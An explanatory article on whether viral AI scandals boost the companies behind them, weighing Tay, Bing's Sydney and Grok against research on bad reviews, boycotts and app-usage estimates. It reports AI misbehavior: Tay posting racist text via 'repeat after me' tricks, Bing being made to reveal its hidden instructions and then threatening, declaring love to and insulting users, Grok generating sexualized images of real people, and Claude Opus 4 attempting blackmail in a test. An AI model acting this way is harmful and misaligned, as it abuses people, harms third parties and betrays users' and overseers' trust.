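# Does viral AI misbehavior work as marketing for the company that shipped it?

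## What does it mean for an AI scandal to work as marketing?

Viral AI misbehavior is conduct by a released AI system that breaks its maker's stated rules or public norms and spreads widely in the press or on social media. In January 2026, for example, governments condemned the chatbot Grok for making sexualized images of real women and children. Europe and India announced investigations, and three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores, in a statement from Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. But over the same weeks, the Grok app rose from 44th to 4th place in Apple's App Store and from 62nd to 13th on Google Play, according to Molla, in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings*.

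Three products come up repeatedly in this debate. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that began posting racist and abusive messages in March 2016, partly because users coaxed it to. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Sydney was the internal name of the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. *Microsoft hits the publicity jackpot with unhinged Bing* (Bicheno, 2023) recounts how it declared its love to one reporter and likened another to Hitler in February 2023. Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, praised Hitler in July 2025. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that it posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women six months later.

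For a company's owners, an AI scandal works as marketing if the company ends up with more revenue or a higher value than it would have had without the scandal, after subtracting fines, lost customers and the cost of repairs. The company need not have intended this. Commentators often use a weaker sense, in which publicity alone is enough. Bicheno wrote within days of the Sydney transcripts that they had given Bing its most publicity in years. That was a fair claim about publicity, but it doesn't establish whether Microsoft made any money from the episode.

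### Why attention might be worth having

The belief that publicity is valuable whatever its content owes a good deal to an older argument about attention. In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, 2015). Information uses up people's attention, so the more of it there is, the more carefully they have to choose what to look at.

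Simon was writing about how organizations should handle information, but his argument extends easily to selling products. A person with a phone can choose among many chatbots and will probably look into two or three. A company that wants to be one of them normally pays for advertisements or free trials. A scandal brings attention without that expense, and people who spend an hour reading about Grok have an hour less to read about its rivals. The argument explains why attention is scarce, but it doesn't establish whether attention to a product's worst behavior is worth anything.

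There is decent evidence that some kinds of bad news get disproportionate attention. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2011) tracked all 6,956 articles on the *New York Times* home page over three months in 2008, about a fifth of which reached the paper's most e-mailed list. Human raters scored a random 2,566 of them for anger, anxiety, awe and sadness, and the analysis controlled for how long and how prominently editors had displayed each article. Articles that scored one standard deviation above average for anger were 34% more likely to make the list, about the same increase as from 2.9 extra hours as the site's lead story. The same difference in score raised the likelihood by 21% for anxiety and 30% for awe, but lowered it by 16% for sadness.

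So it isn't negativity as such that spreads. Positive articles did better than negative ones overall, and Berger and Milkman attribute the pattern to arousal: anger, anxiety and awe stir people to act, and forwarding a story is an act. They tested this in small experiments, one of which happens to concern a company behaving badly. Forty-five participants read about United Airlines damaging a band's guitars, in either an infuriating version or a milder one. Willingness to share averaged 5.71 out of 7 for the infuriating version and 3.37 for the other, and participants' own ratings of how fired up they felt accounted for much of the gap. A chatbot that professes love or praises Hitler can produce anxiety, anger and some amusement all at once, which on this account is close to ideal material. (Disgust, perhaps the more natural reaction to Grok's images, had no detectable effect, though few *Times*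 articles provoke it.)

Clicking follows a different pattern from sharing. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used data from Upworthy, a website that showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors. After filtering, they had 12,448 trials with 205 million headline views. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Because Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, the wording must have caused the difference. The effect is small, though, since the average click rate was 1.39% and one more negative word therefore meant about three extra clicks per 10,000 views. Words expressing fear reduced clicks, and the result for anger was inconclusive.

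The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sharing is public, unlike clicking, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that anger and fear may matter more when people choose what to show others. For an AI scandal, the sharing result is probably more relevant, since a shared post reaches people who weren't looking for chatbot news. Neither study measured whether people installed or bought the product in the story.

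### From incident to money

Between a shocking screenshot and a company's bank account lie several steps, and people can drop out at each.

| Step | What happens | Usual measure | Weakness of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Stories and posts spread | Article counts, search interest | Google reports search interest relative to its own peak, not as a number of people |
| Awareness | More people know that the product exists | Surveys | Pollsters rarely have one running in the right week |
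| Trial | Some of them try it | Downloads, chart rank, website visits | A download may be a moment's curiosity |
| Retention | Some of those keep using it | Daily or monthly active users | Totals mix new users with old ones |
| Payment | Some subscribe | Subscriber counts, app revenue | App-store figures omit sales made elsewhere, and revenue isn't profit |
| Company value | Investors revise what the firm is worth | Share price, or the price in a funding round or takeover | One chatbot may be a small part of a large firm |

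Daily or monthly active users are the people who use a product at least once in a given day or month. For share prices, researchers use an event study to estimate the abnormal return, which is how far news moved a share's price beyond what would be expected from the market's movement.

A simple product describes the middle of the path:

$$\text{paying users} = A \times c \times r \times p$$

Here $A$ is the number of people aware of the product, $c$ is the share of them who try it, $r$ is the share of triers still using it after a set time, and $p$ is the share of those remaining users who pay. Marketers call $c$ conversion (they use the same word for getting people to pay) and $r$ retention. A scandal can raise some of these terms and lower others. The awareness effect is the rise in use or sales from a larger $A$. The evaluation effect is the change in use or sales that comes from people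 thinking better or worse of a product they know, and it works through $c$, $r$ and $p$.

A scandal's effect depends partly on how well known the product already is. Suppose 20% of the public has heard of a chatbot and 10% of those people have tried it, or 2% of the public. If a scandal doubles awareness to 40% but lowers the share of those people who try it to 6%, the share of the public who have tried it still rises to 2.4%. Now suppose 90% of the public already knows the chatbot. Even if the scandal reaches everyone else, a drop in that trial rate from 10% to 9% cancels the gain. The same behavior can therefore help an obscure product and hurt a famous one. Marketing researchers have found a similar pattern with bad reviews of unknown and well-known authors.

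The formula overstates the value of scandals in one respect. It counts people who learn of a chatbot from an outrage the same as people who hear about it from a colleague, though the first group may well be more likely to try it for an evening and leave. Most apps lose over half of their new users within a week even without a scandal. Paying users don't guarantee a profit either. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Grok Bot is growing fast* that the product had 800,000 paid weekly users in November 2026, and that Musk admitted serving them cost too much relative to the revenue they brought in.

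### Where the user figures come from

Companies seldom publish daily downloads or retention, so most claims about what a scandal did to an app rest on estimates by outside firms. These firms use broadly similar methods. Apptopia's *How do you calculate your downloads and revenue estimates?* reports that more than 225,000 apps share their true figures with the firm. Apptopia also scans the stores every hour for public information such as rank, ratings and price, which its statistical models use to estimate figures for apps that don't share theirs. Appfigures trains its models on hundreds of thousands of apps. Sensor Tower also uses a panel of people whose devices report what they use, and recommends its numbers for "directional analysis".

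Sellers of app data have been embarrassed by revelations about their methods. In 2020 BuzzFeed News reported that Sensor Tower collected usage data through ad-blocking and VPN apps that it owned. In 2021 the SEC, the US markets regulator, found that App Annie, then one of the largest sellers of app data, had secretly used clients' confidential figures for more than three years to adjust its model's estimates and make those estimates more valuable to trading firms. App Annie paid a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. It later became data.ai, which Sensor Tower bought in 2024.

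The best public check on the accuracy of these numbers covers websites, not apps. *Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2022) compared a year of estimates from the traffic firm Similarweb with Google Analytics records for 86 sites. Similarweb's averages were 19.4% lower for visits and 38.7% lower for unique visitors, but the two services ranked the sites in a similar order. Similarweb tells customers to expect its trends, but not its exact numbers, to match their own data. This is a reason to trust the direction of a change in one firm's estimates more than any single figure, and to be wary of comparing one firm's January estimate with another firm's May estimate.

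News outlets have reported different market shares from the same firm's data. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) gave ChatGPT 52.9% of the US market in January 2026, while Fortune (2026) gave it 45.3%, both citing Apptopia. For Grok, Reuters reported 17.8% and Kantrowitz (2026), whose newsletter first published the data, reported 15.2%. Reuters' percentages look like shares among just three chatbots (ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok), and the lower ones look like shares of a wider market. The three shares Reuters printed add up to 100%. The lower figures for the same chatbots add up to 85.7%, and dividing each of them by 85.7% gives the Reuters numbers to within a tenth of a point. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT below half only later in the spring, at 46.4% on May 31, according to Pearl (2026), in *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly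 Has Less Than Half*.

Company figures are also unclear about who counts as a user. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, counted 117 million monthly users of "Grok AI features" in March, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). That phrase could include people who tap a Grok button inside X but have never installed the Grok app.

Chart rank, which the January puzzle rests on, is the weakest of these measures. Apple keeps its formula secret, but *A Tale of Two Countries* (2021), a study of app popularity during the pandemic, lists downloads, ratings, the number of ratings and the speed of growth among the known factors. A jump of forty places therefore shows that Grok was gaining quickly compared with other apps, but not how many people installed it or kept using it.

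### What would have happened anyway

Even if the estimates are right and use rose after the scandal, the scandal may have contributed nothing to the rise. Its effect is the difference between actual use and the use that would have occurred without the scandal, all else being equal. Nobody can observe that second quantity, called the counterfactual, so measuring the scandal's effect depends on how well one can estimate the counterfactual.

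The usual obstacle to crediting a scandal with growth is a confound, something else that happened at the same time and could explain the same change in the data. There were several for Grok in January 2026. Its downloads and revenue were already accelerating in the autumn, according to Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year*, so some of January's growth would have happened anyway. X also promoted Grok in its navigation bar and bundled it with paid subscriptions, and an analyst at the research firm Emarketer told Reuters that this cross-promotion was probably the biggest reason for the growth. The period also began the day after Christmas, when people are setting up new phones.

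Molla noted that xAI responded to the outcry by limiting image generation on X to paying users but left the separate Grok app largely untouched. This gave anyone who wanted the images for free a new reason to install the app. If many people did, the charts partly reflected users moving from one of Musk's products to another.

A common remedy is to compare the product with similar products that had no scandal. If Grok's downloads had risen by 60% over the holidays and its rivals' by 25% (invented figures again), the growth specific to Grok would be 28% (1.60 / 1.25 = 1.28). This comparison removes the effect of Christmas but not of X's promotion, which only Grok received. It also overstates Grok's gain if Grok took its new users from those rivals, because losing them would have lowered the rivals' growth.

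Better evidence would settle most of this:

1. Daily downloads and active users for several months before the incident, to see whether the line bends when the coverage starts or had bent already.
2. A comparison between places where the same product had the same promotion but the scandal got very different amounts of coverage.
3. Answers from new users, within days of joining, about where they had heard of the product and what they wanted it for.
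4. Retention and payment among people who joined during the scandal, set against people who joined the month before.
5. Several incidents, some of them far from any product launch, so that no single coincidence can account for the pattern.

The company holds the first, third and fourth of these and has little reason to publish them. The Upworthy trials could give a clean answer because they randomized who saw what, but no company is going to randomly choose which customers see a scandal. Outside researchers mostly have to work with the second and fifth, using estimated data.

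### Three kinds of case

People file quite different events under "AI scandal", and the counterfactual differs between them.

Sometimes the scandal is an **unintended failure**, in which the system does something that its maker didn't want and that few customers would pay for. Tay is a clear example, and Sydney a fairly clear one. Because the behavior itself appeals to so few customers, any gain has to come mainly through awareness and curiosity. The company can fix the fault and keep whatever awareness it gained. The outcome should be compared with what would have happened if the same product had launched on the same day without the failure.

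Grok's image scandal was largely about a **permissive feature** that some users want. The company leaves its guardrails (the training, filters and rules that stop a system from producing certain outputs) weak, and some customers come for the same outputs that the public condemns. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic. Critical articles therefore also advertise the feature to people who want it. The phrase "without the scandal" also becomes ambiguous, because it could mean the same feature with no press coverage or no such feature at all. If demand for the images drove the growth, Grok might have grown nearly as much without the coverage but a good deal less without the feature. In that case, the misbehavior would have earned xAI a lot even though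 the coverage earned it little, and fixing the problem would mean losing customers.

The remaining kind is **bad behavior in a test that the company itself reports**. AI companies publish system cards, which describe how a model behaved in tests before release, and some of the results are alarming. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a staged scenario, and newspapers covered it widely. This isn't strictly viral misbehavior, because it happened in a test and had no real victim, but the headlines can look much the same. In this case, though, the company decides what to disclose and when. Readers might see such a report as a warning about the product, a sign of the company's honesty, or proof that the model is powerful. The effects of these interpretations are hard to separate in usage figures, because a system card usually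 comes out on the day the new model goes on sale.

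## When does bad publicity raise sales, and when does it lower them?

The effect of bad publicity on sales is easier to measure for novels than for chatbots, because the publicity doesn't usually arrive on launch day. The *New York Times* tends to review a novel some weeks after its release, when its weekly sales already show a trend. In *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010) used these reviews to show that harsh ones lowered sales for famous authors and raised them for obscure ones.

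### What bad reviews did for novels

The research began with a simpler answer. Sorensen and Rasmussen (2004), in *Is Any Publicity Good Publicity?*, obtained weekly sales of 175 hardcover novels from Nielsen BookScan, a firm that collects scanner data from booksellers. The *Times* may pick books that would have sold well anyway, so they compared each novel only with itself, over about nine weeks around its review. Their model was

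$$\ln\left(\frac{s_{i,t}}{s_{i,t-1}}\right) = x_{i,t}\,\beta + u_{i,t}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the number of copies of book $i$ sold in week $t$, and $x_{i,t}$ contains factors that could affect sales that week, such as a review, the season, the time since release, or a mention by a television book club. $\beta$ gives the size of each effect, and $u_{i,t}$ is the variation left unexplained. The effect of a review is therefore how far it moves sales from the path they were already on.

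Good reviews raised book sales by 62.9% in the following week, and bad reviews raised them by 34.4%. Sorensen and Rasmussen concluded that any publicity is good publicity for books, and that reviews work largely by telling readers that a book exists and what it is about. If so, reviews should help little-known authors most. They tested this, but they combined good and bad reviews, and their estimates were too imprecise to settle the question.

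The 2010 paper enlarged the sample to 244 novels and split the reviews both by verdict and by how many books the author had already published. Converted into percentages, its estimates are:

| Author's earlier books | Sales after a good review | Sales after a bad review |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | +41% | +45% |
| 2 to 9 | +32% | +15% |
| 10 or more | +52% | −14% |

(Berger and colleagues give the last figure as −15%, apparently because they read the coefficient, −0.145, directly as a percentage.) For a new author, a bad review raised sales about as much as a favorable one. Sales of *Fierce People*, by a little-known novelist, more than quadrupled after a reviewer complained that its characters had no personalities.

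The two best-known estimates are imprecise. The estimated fall in sales for established authors is based on 23 novels, and the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about −29% to +5%. For new authors, the interval runs from about −2% to +116%. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant (p < 0.05), and the argument depends only on that difference. Still, both papers cover novels released from 2001 to 2003, so their samples must overlap heavily, and the second is more a refinement of the first than an independent test.

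The definition of a bad review also matters. The *Times* doesn't give star ratings, so the researchers had a program flag sentences likely to contain an opinion, such as those with the author's name or the word "writing", then shuffled them and judged each one as positive, negative or neutral. A review was bad if fewer than half of its flagged sentences were positive. The average review had about seven such sentences, so a bad one might contain four complaints and three compliments. The method also ignored intensity, so a review with five mildly kind sentences and one calling the book the worst ever written would not count as bad. Bad reviews in this sense are very different from news that a chatbot praised Hitler, and Berger and colleagues expected very negative publicity to turn most people away.

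The reviews probably caused the jumps. For 33 novels with regional data, sales rose by about 125% in New York City, where the newspaper has the most readers, and by about 55% elsewhere. Much of the increase disappeared in the following weeks, according to the 2004 paper.

It is less certain why bad reviews raised sales for unknown authors. Readers may take even a hostile *Times* review as a sign that a book was worth a critic's time. Berger and colleagues reject this explanation because established authors should then have gained too. That reply isn't quite sufficient, because readers already know that a famous novelist is worth a critic's time and would learn this from a review only if the novelist were unknown. Their experiments address the explanation better.

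### Remembering the name and forgetting the verdict

In the first experiment, 252 people read a favorable or unfavorable review of a book. Some were told the book was *The Appeal*, an eagerly awaited John Grisham thriller, while others read the same words about *The Report*, a book the researchers had made up. Participants rated how likely they were to buy the book, some right after reading the review and others after a long series of unrelated tasks.

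Grisham's book did worse after the bad review whether people answered immediately or after a delay. The invented book also did worse when people answered immediately, but after the delay it made no difference which review they had read. Berger and colleagues argue that people know too little about an unfamiliar product to have anything to attach a verdict to, so they soon forget the verdict and remember only that they have heard of the product.

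The second experiment, with 137 people, added a comparison with reading no review. Before and after the review, participants marked their awareness of each book on an unnumbered line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 700. Awareness of the invented book rose by 48 points among people who had read about it and by 9 among those who hadn't. Awareness of Grisham's book didn't change detectably. After a delay, the bad review made people less likely to buy Grisham's book and more likely to buy the invented one (p = 0.06 for the latter). The rise in awareness statistically accounted for much of the rise in willingness to buy. People didn't think any better of the invented book, which counts against the idea that a review confers prestige.

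The delays in these experiments lasted only as long as some filler tasks, so the results show that a verdict can fade from memory faster than a name, but not what happens over months. The first design had no group without a review, and the second had no group that answered immediately, so neither can show whether a bad review helps an unknown product more than no review while the criticism is still fresh. That is the comparison needed for a product that people can try within seconds of reading about it.

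### The condition for a gain

Sorensen and Rasmussen had already treated sales as awareness times conversion in 2004. Let $N$ be the population, $a$ the share who are aware of the product, and $c$ the share of those people who buy it. If $a'$ and $c'$ are the same shares after the bad publicity, sales go from $Nac$ to $Na'c'$. They rise only if

$$a'c' > ac, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{a'}{a} > \frac{c}{c'}$$

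In words, awareness has to grow by a larger factor than conversion shrinks by. Two invented products show the contrast:

| | Awareness | Conversion | Share of population buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown product | 10% → 40% | 5% → 3% | 0.5% → 1.2% |
| Famous product | 95% → 99% | 5% → 4% | 4.75% → 3.96% |

The unknown product gains even though its conversion falls by two fifths, against one fifth for the famous one, because its awareness quadruples.

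Awareness can't exceed 100%, so the awareness a scandal adds can offset only a limited drop in conversion. Sales can rise only if conversion falls by a smaller proportion than the share of people who hadn't heard of the product. If 95% of people already know a product, a scandal that cuts conversion by more than 5% can't raise its sales, however far the news spreads. If only 10% know it, sales could in principle rise despite a cut of almost 90%.

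It helps to separate the people who already knew the product from those who learn of it through the scandal, because they may react differently. Let $c_o$ be conversion after the scandal among the first group and $c_n$ conversion among the second. Sales rise if

$$(a' - a)\,c_n > a\,(c - c_o)$$

The left side is the buyers gained among people who have just learned of the product, and the right side is the buyers lost among everyone else. The unknown product gains 0.9% of the population as buyers and loses 0.2%, while the famous one gains 0.16% and loses 0.95%.

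The word "aware" is the weak point in this argument, because nearly everyone may have heard of a product without thinking of it when they choose one. Berger and colleagues call how easily a product comes to mind its accessibility. They report that Michael Jackson's albums sold better in 2003 and 2004 at times when newspapers were covering the child molestation charges against him, or his dangling a baby over a balcony. Hardly anyone can have been hearing of Jackson for the first time. If $a$ means the share of people who think of a product when choosing, it can rise even for a famous product. Suppose a scandal raises that share from 30% to 40% and cuts conversion by a fifth, from 5% to 4%. Sales still rise, from 1.5% of the population to 1.6%. Berger and colleagues describe the Jackson data as far from conclusive, and the established novelists they studied seem to have gained nothing from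 the reminder. But the Jackson example is a reason not to assume that a famous chatbot can't gain more attention.

### When loyal customers forgive

Conversion tends to fall less among customers who are committed to the brand. In *Consumer Response to Negative Publicity*, Ahluwalia, Burnkrant and Unnava (2000) found that these customers tend to argue against bad news about the brand, which blunts its effect on them. A company with many committed customers therefore has a smaller loss on the right side of the inequality above.

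This protection depends on how bad the news is. In a study of attitudes to a retailer, Liu, Wang and Wu (2009, *Moderators of the negativity effect*) found that commitment softened the reaction to moderately negative publicity but not to extremely negative publicity. *Product Recalls and the Moderating Role of Brand Commitment* (2014), which combined a laboratory experiment with an event study, found that highly committed customers reacted less strongly than others to mild recalls but more strongly to severe ones.

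How serious a failure seems depends partly on the customer. A recall for faulty brakes alarms drivers in general, but an obscene output may not bother people who chose a chatbot for its weak guardrails.

### Goya's beans and Bud Light

Most AI scandals are better compared to boycotts than to bad reviews, because they give people a moral objection to the company rather than a reason to think they won't enjoy the product.

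In July 2020 Robert Unanue, the chief executive of the Latin food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Latino leaders called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", a campaign to buy Goya's products. Only 18 of more than 1,500 news stories with Goya in the headline mentioned the buycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023).

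Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, examined the purchases of 33,486 households and estimated that Goya's sales rose by 22%, although the coverage had suggested a drop. Unanue, Goya's CEO, claimed a 1,000% increase. Sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, and Latino customers, the core of Goya's business, didn't detectably cut back. The gain disappeared within three weeks. New customers made up 16.9% of Goya's buyers in the first two weeks, but those from heavily Republican areas didn't keep buying, as INFORMS's *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?* reports. In heavily Democratic counties, a modest boycott effect lasted for up to eight weeks.

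The increase in sales may have reflected support for Unanue's politics or just greater awareness of Goya. Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in *Comment on "Frontiers"*, point out that Trump and his daughter Ivanka posed with Goya products with the labels showing, which might have worked like any celebrity advertisement. Unanue had also announced a large food donation at the same event, which could have affected sales too. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu replied in *Spilling More Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023) that people who had just discovered a brand would probably have kept buying it for longer. They conceded that Republicans may have known Goya less well to begin with, in which case awareness could produce the same geographic pattern of sales. The increase's quick collapse favors their political explanation, but it also fits shoppers who discovered Goya's beans and found them ordinary.

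Bud Light, by contrast, suffered a lasting drop in sales. In April 2023 the brand worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, on a social media post, and conservatives called for a boycott. *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu, 2024) found sales 28% below the level of earlier years in the boycott's first three months and 32% below it in the last quarter of 2023. Researchers including Liaukonytė had said at the time that boycotts driven by social media are often short-lived (MPR News, *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion*, 2023).

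*The impact of the 2023 Bud Light boycott on alcohol purchases* (2026) summarizes a separate study by the economist Aljoscha Janssen, which followed 585 households that had regularly bought Bud Light. They cut their Bud Light purchases by 34% to 37% and replaced only about half of that volume with other beers.

Mittal (2023), a marketing professor, takes the dissenting view that the controversy merely triggered a fall in Bud Light's sales that was years in the making, and blames a mediocre product, unsatisfied customers and poor management. A slow decline can't explain why sales dropped by more than a quarter within three months, compared with the same season in earlier years, but it might well explain some of the later losses. Everything PR's *Has Bud Light Recovered?* (2026) cites an estimate that the brand will sell 19.6% fewer barrels in the United States in 2026 than it did in 2024,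 and one post in 2023 is unlikely to account for all of that.

Bud Light's loss was also a loss for its owner, AB InBev, whose North American revenue fell by $1.378 billion in 2023, according to MASB's *The Bud Light "Brand Divorce" Part 4*.

### Why one recovered and the other didn't

The effect depends partly on how many people already buy the product and could stop. About 7% of American households bought Goya regularly, so few people could meaningfully boycott it, while any shopper could buy a can in support. Bud Light was the country's best-selling beer, and almost every drinker already knew it. In the inequality, Goya had a small $a(c - c_o)$ and many outsiders to win, while Bud Light had a large $a(c - c_o)$ and few outsiders to win.

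Bud Light also had no one to take its side, whereas what offended one group about Goya had appealed to another. Bud Light's parent company issued a statement that satisfied neither camp, and liberals criticized the company for failing to support Mulvaney. Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023) connects the lack of a buycott to that response.

How easily customers can switch brands also matters. Bud Light drinkers could buy Coors Light from the same shelf, and Liaukonytė and her coauthors note that many people can't tell the two apart in blind tastings. Some of Goya's seasonings have no close equivalent. Beer is also often a public choice, while few people see which beans a family buys. Survey respondents who drank socially were more likely to have given up Bud Light than those who mostly drank in private.

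Finally, as Bud Light's sales fell, shops gave it less shelf space and bars removed its taps, so even people with no opinion about the dispute bought less of it. Sales in Democratic counties, down 22% at first, fell further over time. Goya's episode ended before any retailer had a reason to change the brand's shelf space.

Conway and Boxell (2026), in *Consuming Values*, give a better picture of what usually happens than two famous cases can. They used card transactions to track spending at a much larger set of companies that had taken controversial social positions. Customers who most agreed with a widely known stance spent 19% more at the company in the following month, and those most opposed spent 12% less. The differences shrank over time but remained a year later. Revenue rose by about 3% on net, according to BFI's *Consuming Values* (2026), a brief on the same research, which covers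 116 such stances.

That average makes controversy look better for companies than it is, because they tend to take positions that their customers already share. Accidents aren't chosen to match customers' views. Tay's racist posts weren't a stance Microsoft had taken, and it had no group of customers likely to reward it for them. A gain of this kind is more plausible for Grok, to the extent that people see its looseness as a stance against censorship and agree with it.

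### How far this carries over to free chatbots

Most of the differences between a free chatbot and books or beans make a burst of people trying the chatbot more likely, but they are weaker evidence about whether those people keep using it.

The novels in the 2010 study cost about $25 each, so a bad review was a reason not to buy one. Trying a free chatbot takes a minute, so mild interest is enough, and the misbehavior itself can create that interest. Plenty of people might open a chatbot to see whether it will really declare its love, while few would read a novel to check a critic's claim that it is dull. When that happens, a larger share of the people who know about the product try it, and the condition for a gain holds even for a product that everyone already knows.

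Berger and colleagues mention in passing that Hotels.com reported a 300% increase in requests for information about Kazakhstan after the film *Borat* ridiculed the country. The reported increase was in requests for information, not hotel bookings, and a chatbot download is much more like a request than a booking.

Another invented example shows how a scandal can raise downloads but reduce the number of lasting users. Suppose 50 people would ordinarily try a chatbot this month, and 20 of them would stay. A scandal puts off 10 of the 50 but attracts 40 other people, 2 of whom stay. If the remaining 40 ordinary users stay at the usual rate, 16 of them do, so 80 people try the chatbot and 18 stay. Downloads are 60% higher than they would have been without the scandal, and the number of lasting users is 10% lower.

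The ease of trying a chatbot also weakens one of the mechanisms behind the novels' gains. A *Times* reader might have visited a bookshop a week or two later, remembering the title but having half forgotten the criticism. Someone who reads about Grok on a phone can install it before finishing the article, while the criticism is still fresh. Curiosity may still produce a gain, but the result for obscure authors can't simply be applied to obscure chatbots. The effect of being little known does carry over, so a challenger such as Bing in 2023 had more to gain from notoriety than a market leader would have.

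The effect on sales also depends on who is harmed. A bad novel disappoints the person who bought it, but Grok's image scandal harmed women who may never have opened the app. The coverage gave Grok's users no reason to think it would serve them any worse. They could still object on moral grounds, but customers act on such objections less often than they voice them. The Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* reports that accounting professor Danye Wang studied more than 500 companies and found that consumer pressure over social conduct rarely succeeds. A company should expect a smaller fall in conversion if its product mainly injures strangers than if it injures its own users, which is uncomfortable because the market then does less to punish the harm.

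Spotify is probably the closest parallel to a chatbot among the cases that have been measured. In January 2022 the musician Neil Young demanded that the streaming service remove his songs because it carried Joe Rogan's podcast, which he accused of spreading misinformation about COVID-19. Calls to cancel subscriptions surged on Twitter, then faded within two weeks. Liaukonytė and colleagues examined card payments from a panel of 1.56 million Americans and found no detectable change in how fast Spotify's subscribers and revenue grew over the following eight weeks. Personal playlists make Spotify a nuisance to leave, and months of saved conversations may make paying chatbot users similarly reluctant to switch.

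The Spotify data cover only paying subscribers, but most people who start or stop using a chatbot during a scandal are probably free users. They have no subscription to cancel, and several rival chatbots are also free, so they resemble Bud Light's drinkers more than Spotify's subscribers. However, people mostly use chatbots in private, so they don't face the social pressure that hurt Bud Light.

A chatbot also depends on other companies to reach its users, as Bud Light depended on shops and bars. App stores can remove it, and employers can decline to license it. Shops gave Bud Light's space to other beers only after months of falling sales, but Apple or Google could remove an app in a day, even while its downloads were still rising.

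## What did Tay and Sydney do for Microsoft?

Microsoft released Tay and Sydney seven years apart, and both became notorious within days. The main commercial difference is that Tay was a research experiment that Microsoft switched off within a day, while Sydney was part of a search engine that earned money from advertising and stayed online. Comparing them gives some idea of how much it matters to have a product ready when people start paying attention.

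### Tay had nothing to sell

Microsoft's researchers and its Bing team released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. They designed it to write like a 19-year-old American and to learn from the people it talked to. Its purpose, as quoted by Motherboard, was to "experiment with and conduct research on conversational understanding". Microsoft had some reason for confidence, because its similar Chinese chatbot, Xiaoice, was talking with 15 million people on the social network Weibo, according to Fortune (2016), and had never attracted the kind of abuse that Tay soon did.

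The team had written safe answers for Tay to give on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police. But users found that Tay would post almost anything if they told it to "repeat after me", and many of its worst tweets were users' own words. Tay wrote others itself. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied, "It was made up". Microsoft began deleting tweets, and after 16 hours it suspended the account. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, or about 100 times a minute.

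Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. On March 25 Peter Lee, its head of research, apologized and wrote that Tay would come back only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, tweeting at itself several times a second to take a rest. These tweets went out to more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft took Tay down again and made the account private.

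Microsoft had almost no way to profit from Tay's fame. Fortune had pointed out on launch day that Microsoft's chatbots were research projects that might never become products "worth selling or buying". Nobody could subscribe to Tay, and after 16 hours nobody could talk to it. Its one asset was its Twitter audience, which Microsoft then closed to newcomers. Tay's successor, Zo, appeared in December 2016, almost nine months later and under a name that meant nothing to people who remembered Tay. Within hours of Tay's accidental return, Microsoft presented a wider plan for software based on chatbots. But the plan was aimed at developers and businesses, and a bot that had just denied the Holocaust was a poor demonstration for them.

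If Microsoft gained anything, it was probably experience. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later said that Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI and taught it the importance of taking accountability. Diana Kelley, a Microsoft security executive, said in 2019 that learning from Tay had been an important part of expanding the team's knowledge. Both statements are plausible, but executives usually say they learned from their failures. Neither gave an example of a later product that Tay had made safer or more profitable, and whatever Microsoft learned didn't prevent Sydney's misbehavior.

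### Ten days in February 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a new version of Bing that could chat, using technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It was a limited preview, and most people had to join a waitlist. The next day a Stanford student got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, which included the internal name Sydney. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, did the same and posted the results on Twitter. A few days later he asked the chatbot what it thought of him, and it searched the web, found his post and called him a potential threat.

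Bing's hostile conversations spread more widely the following week. On February 14, *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) described a chatbot that claimed to feel sad and scared. Two days later the *New York Times* published columnist Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with the chatbot, which also made the front page (Mollman, 2023). Roose had brought up the "shadow self", the psychological idea that people have a hidden dark side, and invited the chatbot to explore its own. According to Bicheno, it wrote that it was sick of being a chatbot and listed destructive acts it might commit. Later, apparently without prompting, it declared its love for Roose and called his marriage a sham. The next day the Associated Press reported on its own exchange, in which the chatbot complained about the reporter's earlier coverage of it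 and, as the argument escalated, compared the reporter to Hitler.

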